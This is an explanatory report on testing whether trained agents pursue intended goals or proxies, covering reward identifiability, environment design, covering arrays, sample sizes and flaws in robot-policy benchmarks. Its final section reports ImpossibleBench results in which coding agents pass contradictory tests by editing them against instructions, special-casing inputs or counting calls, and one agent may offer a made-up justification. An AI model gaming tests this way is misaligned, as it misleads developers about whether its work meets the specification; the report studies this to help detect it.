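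Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why more than one reward may still fit an agent's behavior. The first, representational unidentifiability, arises because the same goal can be written as different rewards. In their setting, where episodes never end, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves optimal behavior unchanged. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are therefore equivalent, so experiments don't need to separate them. Amin and Singh also put constant rewards in this category, because an agent that values every state equally could behave in any way.

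Experimental unidentifiability arises when different goals fit the behavior in every environment so far. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but less. Adding walls can distinguish these cases, because an agent that values both goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. Held-out variants address the same kind of ambiguity.

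If the observer can build any environment at all, a few are enough to recover the reward. The procedure has three stages:

1. Find the best state. The observer arranges the states in pairs, and in each state the agent can stay or switch to the other member of the pair. Its choice shows which one it values at least as much. One environment can contain d/2 pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates.
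2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. Compare every other state with these two. In state s, the agent can stay or take a gamble, which sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it gambles, s is worth no more than the gamble, and the observer makes the next gamble less attractive. If it stays, the observer makes the next one more attractive. Each environment halves the range of possible values for every state at once.

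The total is O(log(d/ε)) environments, where ε is the largest acceptable error on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, this comes to about 21 environments, seven for each stage. For 10,000 states it is about 35.

Few testers could build such environments, which have to send the agent from any state to any other with chosen probabilities. Amin and Singh consider this unrealistic and also analyze an observer with a limited menu of environments. Their greedy rule looks at the least informative result each environment could produce, then picks the environment whose least informative result would eliminate the most possible rewards. They measure the set of possible rewards by its volume. If the best strategy can guarantee to eliminate a volume OPT_n with n environments, the greedy rule eliminates at least OPT_n − ε within

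B = n ln(OPT_n/ε)

environments. Here ε is a volume, not an error in the reward. The logarithm appears because each choice closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap. Getting within 1% of what five ideally chosen environments could guarantee would take 5 × ln 100, or about 23.

This guarantee is weak when there are many states. With 100 states, the set of possible rewards could lose 99% of its volume while the range for each state shrinks by only about 4.5%. Amin and Singh's experiment gives a better idea of how well the rule works in practice.

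The experiment used a 10 by 10 grid in which one random cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The observer could only add or remove walls. With a single maze, the largest error in any cell's estimated value averaged more than 5, even with the best method. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods, which is still enough to confuse a cell worth 1 with a worthless one. The greedy rule matched the random method's final result after 16 mazes. It chose from just ten randomly generated mazes in each round, so even a small set of candidates was enough to reduce the error substantially.

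### Applying these results to trained networks

The easiest assumption to satisfy is that the observer sees the whole policy. In a simulator, a tester can place a memoryless agent in each cell and read its action probabilities directly.

Optimal behavior is a much less realistic assumption. Trained agents die, get stuck and take wrong turns, and in Amin and Singh's method a single mistake can permanently exclude the agent's true reward. The method also requires the agent to act optimally in each new environment from the start. A maze agent that has never encountered random jumps between cells can't know where they are likely to lead. Moving walls is safer than adding such jumps, provided the walls also varied between training mazes.

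Amin and Singh also assume that the agent has a fixed reward over known states. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied does not fit this assumption well, because its choice between the cheese and the corner depended partly on how close the cheese looked in the picture. But a fixed ranking can be a good approximation for choices between objects, as the accuracy of Brown and Young's object scores suggests. Brown and Young modeled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ turns any number into a probability, so their model allows for occasional mistakes.

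Even with a fixed reward, the observer has to define the states correctly. If a state records only the agent's position, the method cannot reveal that the agent values yellow objects or carried keys. This is the same problem as leaving a proxy off a list. The logarithmic result shows what is possible under ideal conditions, but a tester should not use it to plan how many game variants to build.

### Checking a known goal and designing informative environments

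Checking whether an agent has a particular reward takes fewer environments than discovering an unknown one. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) proved in *Value Alignment Verification* that two are enough if the agent is rational and the tester can build any environment. Their proof uses the same kind of gamble. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 under the intended goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent should stay there in an environment where the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best state, and gamble in one where the chance is 65%.

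If the agent chooses correctly in every state, its values are all within 0.05 of the intended ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would lose at most 1 of a possible 10 units of return in any environment with the same states and intended reward. Although there are only two environments, the tester has to check 196 choices when there are 100 states.

Brown and colleagues also tested shortcuts for cases where the tester can see only an agent's actions. One used a set-cover method to find informative paths and checked the agent's action at each step. In small grid worlds, it was almost perfectly accurate and needed fewer checks than testing every state where a wrong action would have serious consequences. No such test can establish exact agreement, because an agent that sometimes acts at random might choose differently next time.

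Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to choose environments that allows for imperfect demonstrations. It assigns a probability to each possible reward R and picks the environment T that solves

max_T min_π E_R[V*(R, T) − V(π; R, T)]

V* is the best possible return, V(π; R, T) is the return of policy π, and E_R is the average over possible rewards. The formula selects an environment in which no single policy does well under all plausible rewards, so observing the expert there should help distinguish those rewards. It avoids unsolvable mazes, which score zero because every policy does equally badly in them.

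The test maze had three goal squares worth 1 and lava squares worth −1. The method chose where to put obstacles and received two demonstrations in each resulting maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goal squares and most of the lava. Repeated demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Randomly generated mazes also failed to reveal all three goals, and some were unsolvable.

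A second maze task, with continuous movement, gave a similar result. Adding demonstrations in one environment did not significantly improve the inferred reward, while adding chosen environments did, up to a total of about 25 demonstrations. On new versions of this maze, the score was 71 with chosen environments and 53 with random ones, where 100 is expert performance and 0 is a random policy. For a simulated running robot, random choice did about as well, with scores of 35 for chosen environments and 40 for random ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

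The environments need to differ in useful ways. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that an inferred reward can transfer to new environments without being fully identified, if the original environments' transition matrices are linearly independent. *CRED* (2026) applies environment design to human feedback by choosing both the environment and the two paths that a person compares.

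### Changing several parameters together

One-factor variants can miss a proxy that is detectable only when two parameters change together. Suppose a CoinRun agent finds the coin by either its yellow color or the wall beside it, and runs right when it sees neither. It takes a yellow coin in mid-level because of the color and a blue coin at the end of the level because of the wall, so it passes both one-factor variants. It fails only when both parameters change, running past a blue coin in mid-level.

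Software testers face similar failures. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. In a NASA database application, 67% of failures required only one parameter to have a particular value, 93% required at most two, and 98% at most three.

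Ten parameters, each with its training value and one alternative, give 1,024 possible settings. Ten of these change exactly one parameter from its training value, and 45 change exactly two. A pairwise covering array is a much shorter list of settings in which every pair of parameters takes all four combinations of values at least once. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, show that the smallest such array for ten parameters has six settings. In the array below, 0 is the training value and 1 is the alternative.

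| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each parameter changes in three of tests 2 to 6. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so ten parameters can each have a different set. Any two parameters change together at least once, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. Since no two parameters change in the same three tests, each also changes at least once without the other. Test 1 covers the case in which neither changes. Covering every combination of settings for any three parameters takes 12 tests.

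Test 1 is the training setting, so the array adds only five variants, half as many as changing one parameter at a time. But each variant changes six parameters, so an agent may fail because the levels are so unfamiliar, and the tester would have to restore parameters one by one to find which change was responsible. One change can also hide the effect of another, for example if the coin moves to mid-level but a narrower layout forces every route through the coin. Some combinations may be impossible to solve.

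Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of a system's bugs. Their evidence comes from conventional software, and a network that combines many weak cues might fail only after more of them change. They also note that a test is of little use unless the tester knows the correct result, so here the tester must predict what each goal requires in every combination. It makes sense to run the ten one-factor variants first, because their results are easier to interpret, and then use the array to look for joint effects.

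### How many levels of each variant

If an agent takes the coin in a proportion p of n randomly generated levels, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 90 successes in 100 levels, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 84% to 96%. With 900 successes in 1,000 levels, it is 88% to 92%, so ten times as many levels make the interval only about three times narrower.

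This formula breaks down when there are no failures, because it gives an interval of zero width. The tester can instead look for the highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time. With a true failure rate of q, the chance of no failures in n levels is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 100 levels without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3%. With 300 levels, the limit is about 1%. Only levels on which the suspected proxy would fail should count toward these totals. If 40% of a variant's levels meet this condition, 300 levels include about 120 that count, and the limit is 2.5%.

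Random levels are also an inefficient way to find a rare failure, so when a parameter has few possible values, it is better to test them all. Suppose an agent fails at just one of the 122 cheese positions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped. A random sample of 300 levels would miss that position about 8% of the time, whereas 122 levels are enough to test every position.

Accidental success increases the number of levels needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

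n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

levels for each agent. The CoinRun agent that collected 59.13% of the moved coins and the baseline that collected 55.50% would each need about 2,900. Putting coins where a coin-ignoring agent rarely touches them can reduce this number far more cheaply than running extra levels.

As in the standard CoinRun test, running more levels gives no information about the effect of a parameter that is the same in all of them. Suppose every coin in the mid-level variant is yellow, and an agent seeking coins would succeed with the same probability as an agent seeking yellow objects. The ratio of those probabilities is 1, so the odds between the two explanations are the same after 10,000 levels as they were before the first. The 3/n limit may show that the agent almost never misses a yellow coin, but its risk of missing a blue one could still be anything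 from 0 to 100%.

### How many trained agents

A tester who wants to know about one agent, perhaps before releasing it, needs to test only that agent. A claim about a training method requires several agents trained with different random seeds, because, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, the seed alone can change which object an agent prefers. If a method produces coin-seekers half the time and agents that ignore coins the other half, testing one agent on 10,000 levels would give a precise result for that agent but mislead the tester about the method, because half of the agents it produces behave differently.

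The calculation for perfect results also applies to agents, with n now the number of training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language-model training, gives the example of no successes in eight runs, where the true success rate could still be as high as 37% by a slightly stricter calculation than the one above. The paper notes that its 200 evaluation questions do not count as 200 independent training seeds. For 50 successes in 50 runs, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives an interval of 92.9% to 100% for the chance that a new run succeeds. Detecting rare behaviors takes many more runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in one agent in 500, a researcher would have to train about 1,500 agents.

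Comparing two training methods also takes many training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 seeds per method, and a 2-point improvement about 100. These figures correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. The spread can be much larger in goal tests, where one agent may almost always take the coin and another almost never. If the tester classifies each agent as a coin-seeker or not, distinguishing a method that produces 60% coin-seekers from one that produces 40% takes about 95 agents per method.

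Studies often use far fewer training runs than they need. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that more than half of the comparisons between five-run averages on a set of Atari games could show an improvement where none existed. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how the 95% interval narrowed with more seeds. The half-width averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs agreed closely, but the next 17 contradicted them. Similar results from three runs are therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent.

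Extra levels do little to reduce this uncertainty. For an average over m agents that each play n levels,

variance of the average ≈ (variance between agents)/m + (variance between levels)/(mn)

Suppose agents' true success rates average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With five agents and 1,000 levels each, differences between agents contribute a standard error of about 9 points, and the random choice of levels contributes less than 1. Using 10,000 levels each would barely change the total standard error, but training five more agents would reduce it to about 6 points. Training usually takes most of the compute, so it makes sense to study a method's consistency in a simple game, such as the small maze Ramanauskas and Şimşek built.

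## One-factor tests for robot policies

The experiments described so far mostly changed one or two features of a simple game. Robotics researchers have built suites of changes for LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm moves household objects. Testing a policy on a full suite shows which features of the scene it depends on, but averaging the results can hide this.

Most policies for LIBERO are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output arm movements. Developers usually start with a network that already handles images and text, then train it to copy recorded demonstrations. This training involves no reward, so the intended goal is to do what the instruction describes. The score is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task.

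### Test scenes that repeat the training scenes

LIBERO has 130 tasks, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, but the usual test covers 40 of them. *LeanWAM* (2026) describes these as four suites of ten tasks, with 50 human demonstrations per task. The Spatial suite puts the same objects in different layouts, the Object suite changes which object the robot must move, the Goal suite changes the goal within one scene, and the Long suite combines several steps in each task.

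Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as the training tasks, and that the starting positions differ by almost invisible amounts. A robot that memorized one motion per task could therefore do well, just as an agent that always runs right does well in CoinRun.

In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues examined the Object suite. Its task files allow the target object to start anywhere in a square 5 cm across, but in six of the ten tasks, the starting positions supplied with the benchmark always put the target at the same point.

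One experiment tested whether a robot could exploit this by giving a hand-written controller the average positions of a can of soup and a basket, but no image or instruction. The controller put the can in the basket in 25 of 30 attempts. When the can's position was drawn from the whole square, the controller succeeded in only 10 of 30. It succeeded in all 30 when it received the true positions, so the new positions were not harder to reach. The experiment covers only one task and does not show that any trained model uses this shortcut.

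The instruction can also be redundant. Hou and Zhao (2026) note that benchmarks like LIBERO assign only one task to each table layout, so a robot can often tell what to do from the picture. LIBERO's Goal suite is an exception because its ten tasks share a scene.

### Five separate changes

LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues' modified benchmark, changes five features separately. The table compares a robot that follows its instruction with one that repeats the motion it learned for each scene, assuming that unfamiliar images do not confuse either robot.

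| Change | Example | Follows the instruction | Repeats the training motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object appearance | A red cup becomes blue | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Instruction wording | "Pick up" becomes "grab" | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Surroundings | The task moves to another table | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Object positions | Two objects trade places | Succeeds | Fails |
| Task | Pick up the bowl instead of the bottle | Succeeds | Fails |

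Only the position and task changes distinguish the two robots. The other changes test whether a policy tolerates superficial differences, which is useful to know but reveals little about its goal.

Zhou and colleagues move objects only to physically plausible places and build new tasks only from objects and actions that appeared somewhere in training. Each new task is therefore a new combination of familiar parts, but it is not strictly a one-factor variant, because the instruction and the condition for success have to change together.

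The three models tested, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all scored above 90% on the original benchmark. OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero in every suite when objects were swapped, and also when the task changed. π0.5's best average with swapped objects was 38%, on the Goal suite.

π0.5 succeeded in at least 88% of episodes on three of the ten tasks, including putting cream cheese in a bowl, and never succeeded on five others. The overall 38% therefore does not mean that it could find a moved object about a third of the time. The maze policies were similar, always finding the cheese in some cells and never in others. Before crediting the model with the three tasks where it had high success rates, a tester should check that swapping the objects changed the motion those tasks required.

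### Missing objects and nonsense instructions

Zhou and colleagues also observed the arm's movements when they moved the target, removed it, replaced it with an unrelated object, or replaced the instruction with nonsense. The arm followed nearly the same path each time, reaching for the usual place even when the target was gone. No robot can succeed when the target is missing, so that test has to be judged by the path rather than the success rate.

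Given these results, a good score on the rewording test doesn't show that a robot understands the instruction. A robot that understands it passes because the new wording means the same thing, but one that ignores it also passes, because nothing it responds to has changed. OpenVLA's scores of 96% to 98% with reworded instructions fit either explanation.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, separated the two explanations by leaving the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, did about as well on the Object suite with no instruction as with the correct one, but much worse on the Long suite. They then changed the target from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, with both in the scene, and made similar substitutions in other tasks. The success rate fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

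These models still use the instruction at least some of the time. All three models that Zhou and colleagues tested score above 90% on the Goal suite, and a robot that ignored the instruction could not tell which of the suite's ten tasks to do. The models may be able to use the instruction to choose among motions they have already learned, but not to put together a new one.

### How a total of 0.52 can hide complete failure

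LIBERO-PRO's leaderboard ranks policies by their average success rate over the five changes and four suites. OpenVLA's total is 0.52, even though it solves none of the position or task variants. Its whole score comes from changes to appearance, wording and surroundings.

*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) splits the totals to show this. Singh and Kanjilal developed the RageVLA policy at the company ragento.ai, and it competes with the other policies in the table. The last row is a calculation for an imaginary robot that repeats its training motions perfectly.

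| Policy | Total | Appearance and wording | Position and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| π0 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| π0.5 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| RageVLA | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Perfect repetition | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The imaginary robot passes three of the five changes, so its total is 0.60. That is higher than the total of any of the six earlier models that Singh and Kanjilal list, even though the robot would reach for empty space whenever an object moved. A developer who tried only to raise the total could improve a policy's tolerance of new colors and tables without making it better at following instructions.

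A tester can avoid this by reporting each change separately and averaging only over changes that distinguish the goals being tested. Even the average of the position and task scores combines two abilities, finding a moved object and carrying out a different instruction, so it helps to report both scores.

### A test that gave robots the wrong instruction

Some of the task scores may reflect an error in how researchers ran the test. LIBERO stores each task in a file that contains the instruction and the condition for success. LIBERO-PRO changes the wording or the task by rewriting the file's contents, but it keeps the same file name. But the benchmark's loading code takes the instruction from the file name, and Singh and Kanjilal report that the usual test programs pass that old instruction to the robot.

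With such a program, the robot never sees the new wording in the rewording test, so the test repeats the original one. The task test is worse, because it gives the robot the old instruction but scores it on the new goal, so a robot that followed its instructions perfectly would fail.

Singh and Kanjilal cite a re-evaluation of π0.5 with both sources of instructions, which was posted in an online discussion of the benchmark's code. On the task change, π0.5 scored 0.04 with instructions from the file names, close to its leaderboard score of 0.01, and 0.26 with the correct instructions. Its rewording score was 0.96 in both cases. Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat these runs and could not determine which instructions each leaderboard entry had used.

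Even with the corrected score, π0.5 failed at the new task about three quarters of the time. The error cannot explain the low position scores, because the instruction is supposed to stay the same when objects move. It also does not explain the blank-instruction results, because LIBERO-Plus removed the text from the model's own input.

The error affects comparisons between policies. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports that its policy averaged 51% over four LIBERO-PRO changes, close to the 53% it gives for π0.5. On the task change, the policy scored 21%, which is below π0.5's corrected score of 26% but well above its leaderboard score of 1%. Testers can catch this kind of error by recording the exact text that reaches the policy in every episode.

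### LIBERO-Plus and changes that leave the goal alone

LIBERO-Plus varies a wider range of conditions: the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the instruction's wording, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of objects. The benchmark contains 10,030 variants, which testers normally run once each.

Most of these changes don't alter the required task or the target's position, so a robot that always reached for the same place could still succeed. Only part of the layout category moves the target. Fei and colleagues found that, within that category, several models performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target moved. They conclude that the models had learned where the targets usually were instead of how to recognize them.

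Changing the robot's starting pose is like moving the start in the small maze described earlier. Both changes can make a policy fail if it has memorized a sequence of movements. When the pose changed, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 37.2%, and π0's fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. These drops look more like a capability failure than competent pursuit of the wrong place. Memorized movements may not be the only cause, because the new pose also changes the images the policy receives.

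Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT. If two changes acted independently, each would multiply the success rate by its own factor. In their separate tests, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with a changed camera view and 76.7% with image noise, so with both it should score

0.971 × (0.597/0.971) × (0.767/0.971) ≈ 0.47

The measured results for pairs were consistently worse than independence would predict.

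By late 2026, several policies scored 80% or more on LIBERO-Plus without training on its variants. *RoboSeed*, by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), reports 80% for the model ABot-M0, and *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5% for a policy that reached 99.0% on the original tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) and *Beyond Which* (2026) both report scores of about 88%.

Success rates also vary widely within these totals. ABot-M0 succeeded in 95% of variants with changed lighting but only 61% of those with a new starting pose. The policy in *ΔWAM* scored 87.8% overall and 60.9% with changed camera views. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 80.4% on the easiest of five difficulty levels and 53.3% on the hardest.

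A high LIBERO-Plus score is also weak evidence that a policy follows instructions. According to *ΔWAM*, π0.5 reaches 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus, but the same model averages only 0.11 on LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes, or somewhat more with corrected instructions.

### Shuffling the positions a robot receives

RageVLA scored 0.72 in total and 0.55 on position and task in its developers' own tests of a single training run. Singh and Kanjilal changed both the training data and the information the policy receives.

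The developers cut LIBERO's demonstrations into stages, such as approaching, grasping and placing, and recorded how the gripper moved relative to the object at each stage. They then put the objects in new random places and shifted the recorded motion to match. For example, if the gripper originally came straight down onto a can, it still does so wherever the can now stands. They simulated every new demonstration and kept the roughly 133,000 that completed the task for training. They also moved tasks to other rooms and tables and had a language model write 20 paraphrases of each instruction.

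The policy takes as input a list of the objects in the scene and their positions, a summary of each camera's view, the instruction, and the state of the arm. A separate part of the system produces the list from a camera image, with a typical error of less than 3 mm.

RageVLA's training therefore no longer kept object positions fixed, so LIBERO-PRO's moved objects are not a true held-out variant for it. The developers took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but their random placement covers the same kind of change. They did not vary the objects' colors or textures, and RageVLA's appearance score on the Long suite is only 0.45.

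A policy trained on so many layouts might still have memorized a motion for each kind of layout. To check, Singh and Kanjilal gave each object in the list the position of another object but left the camera images unchanged. On the Object suite's original layouts, the success rate fell from 0.965 to 0.215 over 200 episodes. When the real objects had also traded places, it fell from 0.965 to 0.03. A policy that ignored the list and repeated stored motions would have been unaffected, especially in the original layouts, so this policy uses the positions it receives.

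The fall in success does not show where the arm went instead. Reaching for the named object's false position would be good evidence that the policy was following both the instruction and the list. But a list that contradicts the images is also unfamiliar input, which might have disrupted the policy. Counting how often the gripper arrived at the false position would distinguish these explanations.

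Removing the list had no effect in the original layouts but cut success to 0.69 when the objects had swapped positions. The policy can therefore find many targets from its other inputs. A tester who removed the list only in the original layouts would have wrongly concluded that the policy did not use it.

### Moving the target step by step

LIBERO-PRO also includes tests that move the target 7 to 35 cm in one of two directions. Singh and Kanjilal ran RageVLA and π0.5 on these tests in the same setup. With the target moved 7 cm, π0.5 still succeeded in over 90% of episodes. Its success rate fell to about 60% at 14 cm, about 10% at 28 cm and zero at 35 cm.

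These results suggest that π0.5 was doing more than repeating a fixed motion. In the audit by Allada and colleagues, the hand-written controller failed every time its grasping point was 4 cm off. The two robots are not directly comparable, but π0.5 could hardly have picked up so many objects 7 cm from their usual places without adjusting to what it saw. It seems to search near the place where it learned to expect the object. The test that swaps objects moves them too far to reveal this.

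RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of episodes with the target moved 28 cm in one direction, but only 49.5% in the other. At 35 cm, half of the test episodes in each direction were impossible because the object was out of reach, the basket had moved off the table, or the file would not load. Excluding these episodes raised RageVLA's score at 35 cm in its better direction from 44.5% to 83%, while π0.5's score stayed at zero.

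### A policy trained only on the original scenes

A policy trained only on LIBERO's original scenes is more informative about truly held-out changes. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for a general-purpose reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. The model writes out its reasoning before choosing each new position for the gripper.

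It completed 74.4% of the original tasks, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. But it kept most of that success when the target positions or the task changed:

| LIBERO-PRO change | Reasoning model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 57.4% | 0.75% |
| Object positions | 57.5% | 20.8% |
| Instruction wording | 73.3% | 95.8% |
| Object appearance | 60.2% | 96.0% |

The π0.5 figures come from Zhou and colleagues, so the problem with the instruction files may affect π0.5's task score. The reasoning model's score is still more than twice the corrected 26%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model kept its original ability to read an instruction and a scene, and that reinforcement learning taught it to act on them. It lost only about 17 points on each of the task and position changes, so most of its success on the original tasks probably did not depend on memorized motions.

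## Test variants for language-model agents

A language model that writes code can learn a proxy goal too. Developers often train such a model on programming tasks and reward it when its code passes a set of automated tests. The tests stand in for the specification, which is the written description of the task. As long as the same code satisfies both, a model that tries to meet the specification earns the same reward as one that only tries to pass the tests. A held-out variant changes the task so that code can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

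The same idea applies to any grader, meaning the process that scores a model's work. The suspected proxy is then a high score from the grader, and the tester needs a case where the grader rewards something that users or developers don't want.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench consists of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench asks for fixes to real open-source projects. The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, alter each task in two ways:

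- The one-off version changes the expected answer in a single test. In one problem, the correct count for a certain input is 2, but the altered test demands 3.
- The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy that demands a different answer for the same input.

Zhong and colleagues instructed the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed test. Code that passes the altered tests must violate the specification, so the researchers call the share of tasks passed the cheating rate.

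The altered SWE-bench tests were checked by running them on the project's real fix and on the unchanged code. Both should fail, so any alteration that either one passed was discarded. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, and after further checks 349 tasks remained in each version. The 103 LiveCodeBench problems could not be checked this way because they have no standard solutions.

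Each of the eight models tested, all from 2025, could submit code up to 10 times and see which tests failed. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting tasks, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, but it worked on those without tools and with different instructions, so the type of problem may not explain the difference.

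The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests despite the instructions, and some wrote code that recognized a test's input and returned the expected answer. Others counted how often a test had called a function so they could return different answers for the same input. GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any text, which satisfied two contradictory tests. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests in the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

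Lack of skill probably doesn't explain these results, because cheating was more common on tasks whose original versions were easier, and passing contradictory tests often takes considerable ingenuity. Agents also rarely passed by accident. When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate on the altered tasks fell nearly to zero. This control resembles the one in CoinRun where the agent could not see the coin.

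The rate is still an imperfect measure of what an agent was trying to do. An agent that tried to cheat and failed counts the same as one that stopped and reported the flaw. A pass can also come from a misunderstanding. In one task, the specification required newer database settings to replace outdated ones, but the altered test passed only if the outdated setting took priority. Claude Opus 4.1 passed the test and described its choice as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misread the task or made up an excuse. A misunderstanding is less likely to explain a pass in the conflicting version, because no sensible reading of the specification requires two answers to the same question.

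### The effect of the instructions

In CoinRun, nobody can tell the agent to look for the coin. A language model receives its goal in words, so the wording is part of the test. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, all of which forbade changing the tests:

| Prompt | Main instructions |
|---|---|
| A | Follow the specification and pass all tests |
| B | Follow the specification |
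| C | Follow the specification, point out flawed tests, and put a correct solution ahead of passing them |
| D | Follow the specification, stop on finding a flawed test, and do not tailor the code to the tests |

GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with prompts A and B. With prompt D, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 cheated 33% of the time. The wording had less effect on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a prompt like B and 54% with one like D.

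Prompt A is a poor test of goals because it contains two incompatible instructions, and an agent that passes the tests has followed one of them. Prompt B removes the instruction to pass the tests, yet both models still cheated on most problems. The drop in cheating between B and D is harder to interpret because D includes instructions to examine the tests, what to do about a flaw, and a ban on a particular way of cheating. A tester would have to add these instructions one at a time to find out which mattered.

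GPT-5's 1% rate shows that it was not pursuing a passing score above all else. On these problems, it seems to have treated the tests as authoritative unless instructed otherwise in the prompt.

An agent also needs a way to end the task without cheating. In the main experiments, an agent that stopped working could still receive another message reporting that its tests had failed. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Part of the original cheating rate therefore came from a setup that repeatedly prompted agents to try again.

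Small inconsistencies in the instructions can also matter. When agents worked on LiveCodeBench with a full set of tools, their instructions said the code "must pass" the tests, but also told them to stop if a test was flawed. Most models cheated more in this setup. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because the models had trained mainly with tools, but the contradictory wording may also have contributed.

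### Did training keep tests and specification in agreement?

*ImpossibleBench* changes whether the tests agree with the specification. The result is a held-out variant only if the two almost always agreed in training. A tester can read CoinRun's generator to check where it puts the coins, but usually can't check a language model's training tasks because developers rarely publish them.

Similar public tasks suggest that the agreement is imperfect. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench were too specific or did not match the task, so they could reject correct fixes. In another coding benchmark, it found a task whose example showed one space at the start of a line while the hidden tests required two, so a model that copied the example exactly would have failed. OpenAI attributes such mismatches to people on open-source projects settling details in long discussions that the task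 description may leave out.

CoinRun's training never rewarded the proxy over the intended goal, but a language model's training may have. If it included coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, then on those tasks it rewarded the model for passing the tests instead of following the specification. Cheating on *ImpossibleBench* could then come partly from a badly written reward as well as from goal misgeneralization, and the cheating rate alone is not enough to tell them apart.

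In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) collected 22 conflicts that arose naturally in recent GitHub projects. They also altered SWE-bench tests in the style of *ImpossibleBench* and report that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated on 81% of tasks.

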